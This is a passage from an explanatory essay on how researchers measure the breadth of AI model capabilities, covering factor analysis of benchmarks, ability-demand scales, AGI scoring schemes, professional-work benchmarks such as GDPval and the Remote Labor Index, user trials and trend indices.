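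Parallel analysis found one factor, but three factors gave better predictions than one. These results are compatible because a pattern with a little useful information can improve predictions even if it is too small for parallel analysis to count as a factor. Parallel analysis counts only patterns larger than those in random data, which is a hard standard to meet with 96 configurations.

The predictive result depends on the method, however. Zhu got it with two kinds of linear regression, but with two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the plain average predicted all four benchmarks better than the three factors did. The estimated factors also seem unstable. The largest, used alone, explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, far less than the plain average did, and Zhu acknowledges that the data only weakly determine this factor.

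The three factors also improved the predictions for academic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain does not show that economic benchmarks measure something special. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Testing whether economic benchmarks add something that academic ones lack would require hiding all four at once, which Zhu did not do.

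Predictions of a model's score on one test from its other scores can be accurate in general but wrong for a particular model. On GDPval, a version of Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored much lower. A company that chose between these models by their other scores could easily have picked the wrong one for office work.

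The main analysis also leaves out MMMU-Pro, the only multimodal test on the leaderboard, because including it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to 66 at most. The dominant factor therefore describes work with text, code and tools. Vision is one of the most likely places to find a separate ability, since Claude Opus 4.8 was better at programming than at copying pictures, and visual tests and agent tasks are at opposite ends of Epoch AI's second component. Zeng and Papailiopoulos included visual tests, which also had positive weights in their general component, so vision is probably not independent of other abilities. But we can't tell from Zhu's results how closely it is related to them.

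### What a general factor says about breadth

A general factor describes only the differences between models, so it can be strong even when every model fails the same kind of task. Suppose three models take tests in law, coding and reading floor plans, and a score of 60% counts as competent.

| Model | Law | Coding | Floor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 65% | 10% |

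Every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 1, so a single component explains all of the variance. Yet all three models are competent at law and coding and very poor at floor plans. The general factor would be just as strong if every floor-plan score were 60 points higher and all three models passed.

Models can also be broadly competent without a general factor. If a group of models all scored between 90% and 95% on the three tests, with the small differences due to luck, their scores would be uncorrelated and there would be no general factor, even though every model was competent at all three tasks. As models improve and more tests become saturated, the general factor could therefore weaken even as breadth increases. The decline that Krakauer reports, even if it is real, doesn't show that models are becoming narrower.

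A strong general factor is more useful for predicting scores that nobody has measured. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, their method predicted the hidden ones with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. When it started from five well-chosen tests, the median error was 3.9 points. This is accurate enough to decide which models are worth testing further, but often not to decide whether a model reaches a standard. Half of the errors are larger than the median, so a model with a predicted score of 72% could well score below 70%.

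Most of a model's scores are close to what its other scores predict, which makes it less likely that a model did well on a single test only by memorising the answers. If it had, that score should be unusually high compared with the rest. But this doesn't rule out that developers have trained their models for all the popular tests, which is roughly Epoch AI's contingent explanation.

Predictions of this kind work for benchmarks that resemble the ones already in the data. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* points out that a set of tests cannot reveal an ability that none of them requires, or one on which the models hardly differ. If no benchmark tests whether a model can notice a missing document in a long legal dispute, factor analysis of the scores cannot show whether models have that ability. Researchers can find such gaps only by listing the abilities that matter and testing each one.

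## Measuring breadth against a list of abilities

In psychology, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of factor analysis of test scores, divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and each of those into narrower ones. *AI Evaluation* (2014) raised the possibility of testing AI systems on broad abilities like these instead of specific tasks.

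Abilities are hard to measure separately because almost every question tests more than one. Calculating a drug dose, for example, takes reading, medical knowledge and arithmetic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the three a model lacks.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") deals with this problem by rating every question on every ability. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover fields of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

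Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and goes up to "5 or more". Every level has a written description and three example questions. In a preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a puzzle in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

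The team had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a joint rating for each one. GPT-4o's agreement with these joint ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

Fifteen models then answered the questions, and the team plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. To limit the influence of other abilities, the team included at each point on a curve only questions that demand no more of any other ability than of the one being plotted. The team defines a model's ability on a scale as roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 results make up its ability profile.

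For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the natural science questions right, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If the team repeated the hardest questions 500 times, Llama's average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. An ability level is thus much less sensitive than a percentage to the mix of easy and hard questions. But a model with an ability of 4.3 fails about half of the questions at that level, so a user who needs 95% success would have to look at much lower levels.

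The profiles help explain why one model can get very different scores on tests of the same skill. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had ability levels of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, and the model scored 90.5%. On the hard part of OlymMATH, which requires levels around 4 or 5, it scored 13.3%. A researcher who used only one of these tests could conclude that the model reasons well or that it can hardly reason, depending on the test.

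Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size. Reasoning models, even those with only seven billion parameters, were better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. Different ways of improving a model therefore improved different abilities, which a single general score would not show.

### What well-known benchmarks demand

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their builders say they measure. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions' demand for that ability averaged at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. The benchmark also could not place high demands on unrelated abilities. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both criteria.

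| Benchmark | What it is said to measure | What it is sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Logical and analytical reasoning, reading | Everyday and social science knowledge |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Knowledge of applied sciences |
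| OmniMath | Olympiad-level mathematical reasoning | Logical reasoning, abstraction, attention, finding relevant information |

The criterion is stricter than it looks because it requires a wide range of demands. If every question on a law test needed level 4 logical reasoning, the test would count as insensitive to logical reasoning, even though nobody could pass without it. A wide range helps locate a model's limit, but a licensing exam only needs to show whether a candidate reaches a set standard, so its questions may well be close to that standard. The LSAT result therefore doesn't show that a model can do well on the test without reasoning.

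The high demands on other abilities are a bigger problem for claims about breadth. A model could fail MedCalcBench because it overlooked a number in a long patient record, and a hospital might wrongly conclude that the model can't do the calculation.

### Predicting success on new tasks

A list of abilities is more convincing if it helps predict results nobody has seen yet. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The program learns from the model's past answers and doesn't use its ability profile directly, so a new model has to answer a large set of questions before its results can be predicted.

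The team measured the predictions with AUROC, which is the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictions averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question reached 0.79 on new tasks.

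The predicted probabilities were also close to the real success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. The predictions are accurate enough to help choose which of several models should answer a question. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that when one success is compared with one failure, the failure has the higher predicted probability about a quarter of the time, so a law firm couldn't rely on the predictions to decide which answers to leave unchecked.

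Of these three cases, new benchmarks most resemble a new job, and the predictions are weakest for them. The questions are also all text, and few require much spatial reasoning or understanding of other people.

The 15 models are now old, and the best of them, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right. The scales have no upper limit, but very few questions are above level 5, so stronger models could saturate the test. The curve-fitting method also assumes that success falls to zero by level 20 and gives this assumption half of the total weight, so the ability estimate for a model that got nearly everything right would depend heavily on it.

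### Ten human abilities and a single score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known score based on a list of abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental skills are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of an educated adult. The score covers ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10%, so a total of 100% would mean AGI.

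| Ability | GPT-4 (of 10) | GPT-5 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 earned 14 of its 27 points for knowledge, reading and writing, the abilities that written exams depend on most. This helps explain how it could pass the bar exam with such a low total. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 13 were for mathematics and reasoning, 12 were for tasks with pictures or sound, and only one was for general knowledge.

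Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, which includes tasks such as recalling what a user discussed the day before. Both also scored zero out of four points on avoiding invented facts, which is part of the memory retrieval score.

The scores depend on the version of the model tested. GPT-4 scores zero for vision, although OpenAI reported results for it on exams with images in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably scored the first public version, which accepted only text. They also describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, rather than a fixed dataset, so two careful assessors could reach different totals.

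In August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived" after the release of GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang named no definition or test, and that nobody had tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

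One of Astra's results also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has an ability. ARC-AGI-3 puts agents in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves them to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard wrapper, but 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. A poor result on a task that needs memory may therefore be due to the wrapper as much as the model. GPT-5's zero for long-term storage could similarly understate what it can do with a good system for keeping notes.

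### Equal averages, different breadth

Two models tested on five abilities could both get a total of 57%, even if one is mediocre at all five and the other is excellent at some and very poor at the rest.

| Ability | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 65% | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 65% | 95% |
| General knowledge | 65% | 90% |
| Remembering past conversations | 65% | 25% |
| Interpreting pictures | 65% | 20% |
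| Average | 65% | 65% |

If 60% counts as competent, the even model is competent at all five and the uneven model at only three. If the standard is 70%, the even model is competent at none and the uneven model still at three. The two models have the same average, so it can't show which is broader.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average in which strong abilities can't fully make up for weak ones. The formula is (mean of sᵖ)^(1/p), where s is the score for each ability. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. The result is the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. For the uneven model, these three averages are 65, 53 and 41, while for the even model all three are 65.

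Fourati takes the average over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls to 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.)

These figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. Both the geometric and harmonic means are zero if any ability scores zero, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If he used 1% instead, GPT-5's result would be about 36% rather than 24%, although a model that can do 1% of memory tasks is hardly more useful than one that can do none.

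His measure also rewards balance, which isn't the same as breadth. It ranks the even model well above the uneven one, although a user who needs at least 70% could use only the uneven one. Counting the abilities that reach a stated standard measures breadth more directly. GPT-4 scores at least 7 points out of 10 on one of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 does so on four.

### When a human test changes for a machine

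NeuroCognition, the benchmark in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapts three tests that psychologists use to examine particular abilities. In Raven's matrices, the test taker completes a pattern. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. In the third, a test of spatial working memory, the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that can't contain one.

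Ten models took the tests as text and as pictures, and they generally did better with text. People did better with pictures on the matrices, getting about 81% right with pictures and 44% with text, although only nine people took the text version. GPT-5 got 54% of the text questions right when it chose from a list of options and 60.5% when it wrote its own answer.

The box test shows how a human test can change when a machine takes it. Much of the difficulty for people is remembering which boxes are empty, and they scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. Models keep nothing between requests, so the researchers always gave them the record. The adapted test therefore requires models to use the information they are given, but not to remember it. Even with the record, GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one comparison when it got only the picture and 0.99 when it also got a text description,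 so its main difficulty seems to have been using the picture.

Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. For the other eight models, the correlation with human difficulty was near zero or negative. This fits the objection that a human test may measure something different in a model.

The paper's factor analysis of 156 models left out these three tests, so it can't show whether they measure separate abilities. For the ten models that took NeuroCognition, overall scores correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, so the total adds fairly little information beyond those benchmarks. The picture matrices may be an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09, but the sample is too small to be sure.

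Researchers also disagree about which human abilities are worth measuring in machines. Zhou and colleagues think measuring working memory and processing speed isn't very insightful for AI, while Hendrycks and colleagues give each a tenth of the AGI score. Speed is an especially awkward choice because the same model can answer faster on better chips.

Human abilities have the advantage of being a familiar standard. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. But they stress that their score doesn't measure specialised professional skills or directly predict automation. A model could score 100% and, like most well-educated adults, still be unable to do a tax adviser's job.

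### Who chooses the list

Psychologists, AI companies and governments have drawn up different lists of abilities. The ADeLe Team compares its list with several others, including one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. For the OECD's list, experts use their judgment to assign levels to AI systems. The team argues that the initial choice of list matters less if researchers then check how well each one predicts real results.

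Comparing lists by their predictions is sensible, but like factor analysis, it can't detect abilities that no test question requires. Adding such an ability to a list wouldn't improve the predictions, so researchers might drop it as useless even if it matters a great deal at work.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality without naming mental abilities. They define it as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how much each task counts. They argue that people who test for intelligence often assume that it is a real property behind success on many tasks, and that a fixed set of tasks can reveal it. Neither assumption is needed to find out whether a model does many things well.

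This definition is closer to what users care about, but someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights. If half the weight goes to programming, a good coding model will look general.

Dhar and colleagues also recognise that an average doesn't show where a model fails, so they propose a second measure, generality. They plot a model's success against task difficulty and divide 1 by the spread of the resulting curve. A model gets a high value if it solves the easier tasks reliably and its success then drops sharply as tasks get harder.

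On its own, this measure can give better models lower scores. Under the formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond it has a generality of about 1.22, while one that does the same up to difficulty 4 has a generality of only 0.43. The figure makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult a task the model can handle.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, although researchers haven't agreed on how to measure breadth. It defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't list the tasks or set a pass mark. Its introductory text suggests that a model counts if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision, in which a model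 learns from raw data without human labels.

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission concluded that defining general-purpose models by a precise list of capabilities was not feasible. It instead presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, text-to-image or text-to-video output. The presumption does not use test scores. A model above the threshold may still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

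Training compute is much easier to check than ten mental abilities, and a company can usually estimate it before training begins. But the threshold is low enough that GPT-3, released in 2020, would exceed it. Companies can use the rule to judge whether the law is likely to apply to them, but not to distinguish a model with four strong abilities from one with ten.

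## Comparisons with paid professional work

Researchers can test whether a model can do a job by giving it some of the work and having people in that job judge the result. This is slow and expensive, but more direct than inferring ability from an exam or coding score. Two such comparisons from October 2025 gave very different results. The best model matched or beat professionals on nearly half of a set of office tasks, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a client's standard. Both figures have since risen a great deal.

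### Office tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of office work. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the highest-earning occupations in each sector that people do mostly on a computer. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220.

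Graders from the same occupation assess a model by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them the professional's. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because Grok's output occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Two graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict depends a good deal on the grader. Each model's score therefore averages nine comparisons per task.

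When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By this measure, the leading models have overtaken experienced professionals on self-contained office tasks.

In the launch results, the strongest models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale work, but every model did badly in some other sectors. Claude did best on spreadsheets, slides and PDFs, and GPT-5 did best on plain text.

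In its own version of the test, described in *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis gives models a web browser and a command line and rates them by comparing their work with one another's. According to CodingFleet, Anthropic reported a rating of 1,932 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 1,769 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 72% of the time. These ratings track progress between models but don't measure how any model compares with a professional.

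Good work from a model saves less time than its speed suggests, because someone has to check it. Professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster. Reviewing its work took another 109 minutes. If a professional reviews each piece and redoes the 61% that didn't beat the human version, the average time is about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404), only 11% less than doing everything by hand.

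If a model's work were good enough 83% of the time, the same calculation would give about 182 minutes, less than half the original time. Reviewing would take more than half of those minutes, so further gains would depend mostly on how much checking people still felt was necessary.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on work that freelancers had already done for pay. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects come from the freelance site Upwork and include 3D models, building plans, videos, music and web applications. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

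The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about six percentage points either way, so the increase is too large to be due to chance.

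Changes in the agents' budgets and setup probably contributed to the rise up to July, along with better models. The first agents could spend at most $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it had no further objections or the money ran out.

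The early successes were mainly in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval. The most common fault in failed projects was poor quality (45.6%), and 35.7% were incomplete. In some failed projects, the design of a house differed from one 3D view to the next.

In the July examples, Fable 5 made a much better 3D model of an engagement ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the two didn't match. The Center for AI Safety judged that none of Fable 5's work on the three example projects was good enough to accept.

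Fable 5.2's result of 41.3% is strong evidence of progress on varied work, but weaker evidence of breadth, because it doesn't show which kinds of project the model completed.

Other tests suggest that some weak areas are improving quickly. In July, the Center for AI Safety listed transcribing music among the jobs AI still could not do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* later reported a score of 0.84 for reading printed string quartets, up from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading sheet music is a different skill from transcribing music by ear, but models used to be weak at both. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the score rose from 83.3% to 95.9%.

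The index still depends on human reviewers. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people had accepted. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order (a correlation of 0.90). However, as with the Polish legal judgments that GPT-4o marked, the automatic grades were far too high to determine whether work met a fixed standard.

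### Length, missing context and strict grading

Freelance projects take longer than GDPval tasks, which may be one reason the two benchmarks' results differed in 2025. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their results fell steadily as tasks got longer. The median GDPval task takes five hours by the GDPval team's estimate, but 2.34 hours according to later annotations that *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports. Both figures are well below the 11.5 hours for freelance projects.

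Within the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly and completed others that would take a person hours. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between these results and those on GDPval. The kind of work probably matters more, since many of the index's freelance projects require video, sound or 3D design, while GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides.

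GDPval tasks also come with unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in a file, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Long-serving employees often know such things without being told, so the standard version of the test removes one of the harder parts of office work.

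Some failures were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs originally had black squares in place of some characters. With a longer prompt that included instructions to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, the model did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. A model that loses marks for formatting may therefore need only a better prompt or wrapper.

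Work that scores low on these tests can also be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts look again at tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. In about 29% of their ratings, these experts judged the model's work bad or catastrophic, with about 3% catastrophic. In another 23%, they judged it better than the professional's. In most of the rest, they judged it usable but weaker, which may be good enough for a company with no expert available.

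Other tests of office work count a task as a success only if every detail is right. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) contains 70 workplace requests about large spreadsheets, with an average of 11 requirements each. The best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts, and the median configuration did so in 19.3%.

Strict grading may explain much of the gap between 38.3% and a perfect score. If a model met each of the 11 requirements 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would meet all of them only about 40% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough estimate.

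Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both an overall score and a full-pass rate for 122 professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% overall but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. The full-pass rate matters more if someone will use the work without checking it, because even one wrong total in a tax return can be costly. The overall score better indicates how much a model could help an accountant who reviews everything.

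### Code that passes its tests but not a review

Code that passes every test can still be unacceptable to the project it was written for. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

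Maintainers disagree about style, so METR also asked them to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The newer Claude models made fewer serious mistakes and wrote cleaner code, and GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality.

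METR doesn't take this as proof that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. OpenAI also notes that programmers wrote the original reports for one another and often clarified them in long discussions. A good part of the gap here may come from missing feedback and context.

The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. FrontierCode 2.0 tests more directly whether code is acceptable. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, which suggests that the gap hasn't closed on harder tasks.

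METR's early-2025 trial found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers on their own projects, even though the best models could already solve around half of SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up, but it considered its new data unreliable. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR also reported that some kept tasks out of the study when they expected AI to speed them up, so the true benefit was probably larger than the data showed.

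Epoch AI looked at 7,524 changes that OpenAI's public Codex project accepted between April 2025 and June 2026. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than an experienced programmer could in 24 hours without AI. Three AI models estimated how long the work would take without AI, and the result may not apply to ordinary software teams because the project belongs to an AI company. But the project had accepted all of these changes, a step at which many of the patches in METR's study failed.

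### Patients and lawyers using models

A model that gives good answers can still help little if the person using it leaves out important facts or misunderstands the reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and participants had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

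When the models got the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and sometimes didn't act on correct suggestions.

This trial is important for interpreting results on medical exams, where the best models now answer almost every question correctly. An exam question includes the relevant symptoms, but a worried person may not know which symptoms are relevant, and a doctor makes up for this by asking questions.

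The models in the trial are now old. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at asking specific questions when missing information could change its answer, which might prevent some of these failures. Finding out how much of the gap remains would require a new trial with current models.

Trained users can get more from a model. In the randomised trial *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 American law students six realistic legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview made the students considerably more productive on most tasks and deepened their analysis, though some of the work they produced with it contained invented material. Unlike most patients, who can't check a diagnosis, law students know what a good memo should contain and can check its citations.

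Models did much worse on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which has them do legal work on their own. According to CodingFleet, Fable 5 scored 13.3% in June 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. A year earlier, o3 had earned several A+ grades on law school exams. Strict grading could explain part of that difference, as it does for spreadsheets. Fable 5's score is also out of date, because its successor, Fable 5.2, completes more than twice as many freelance projects.

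### Tests made for each occupation

GDPval covers less than 5% of American occupations, and extending it to the others would be expensive. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that collecting GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000. To reduce the cost, Wan and colleagues used language models to write typical requests for each job. Another model then compared each tested model's answers with those from o3-mini.

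New tests with 50 requests for each of 43 GDPval occupations cost less than $1,000 in total to produce. Within an occupation, model rankings on the new test and on GDPval had an average correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval results at least as well as general benchmarks did, and seven of nine results were statistically significant.

This modestly supports testing each occupation separately. Wan and colleagues tested only ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. With so few models, a correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.91. Model rankings were also similar across most kinds of work, which fits Zhu's finding that a plain average of other benchmarks predicts economic scores fairly well. A company choosing between models may therefore learn little more from a test for its own field, but it would still need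 one to find out whether the best model is good enough.

Models' performance differed most when instructing or advising people and least when keeping records. General benchmarks concentrate on a small part of the economy. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics such as maths and coding, while related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs.

Researchers estimated how much time a chatbot could save in 857 occupations. They had a language model simulate a worker, divide each task into steps and rate how much a chatbot would help with each step. The results suggest that in 46.6% of occupations, models could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. An older method, which starts from a list of what models can do, gave a figure of 68.7%.

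The step-by-step method gives a lower figure because it picks up obstacles that a list of abilities misses. For example, a chatbot can easily write a message telling a restaurant customer that their table is ready, but it saves the host almost no time unless it can see the waiting list and send the message itself. The most common obstacle was physical work. Others were live conversation, private data and company software the chatbot couldn't use. A company can remove some of these obstacles by giving an existing model access to its systems, without waiting for a more capable one. The percentages are rough because the workers are simulated.

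## Trend studies of how fast capability is growing

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. But a single test can measure progress only for a while, because scores usually start near zero, climb quickly and then level off as the test becomes saturated.

Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top within months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. A chart of this tier alone would show sudden progress and then, because only 12 points remain, a sharp slowdown, even if models kept improving at maths at a constant rate. On a small set of tests, noise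 alone can also look like a slowdown, as may have happened with the Maryland law exams.

Averaging many tests and replacing the outdated ones creates another problem, because a trend line drawn through scores from different versions of the average would be meaningless. At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first ran it on its Intelligence Index, but the same model scores 53 on version 4.3. The score fell because the firm changed the tests, most recently by moving to a harder version of Terminal-Bench and adding a test of office automation, and not because the model became worse. Each version of the index can still be used to compare models with one another.

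### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models released years apart. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. The method can compare two models that share no benchmarks. For example, if GPT-4 was tested only on old benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 only on new ones, they can be compared through models released between them that were tested on some of each. The method relies on the general factor, which is the tendency of models that do well on one benchmark to do well on others.

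The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare candidates who answer different questions. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark with a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

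Those scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope gives the same predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for all the other values.

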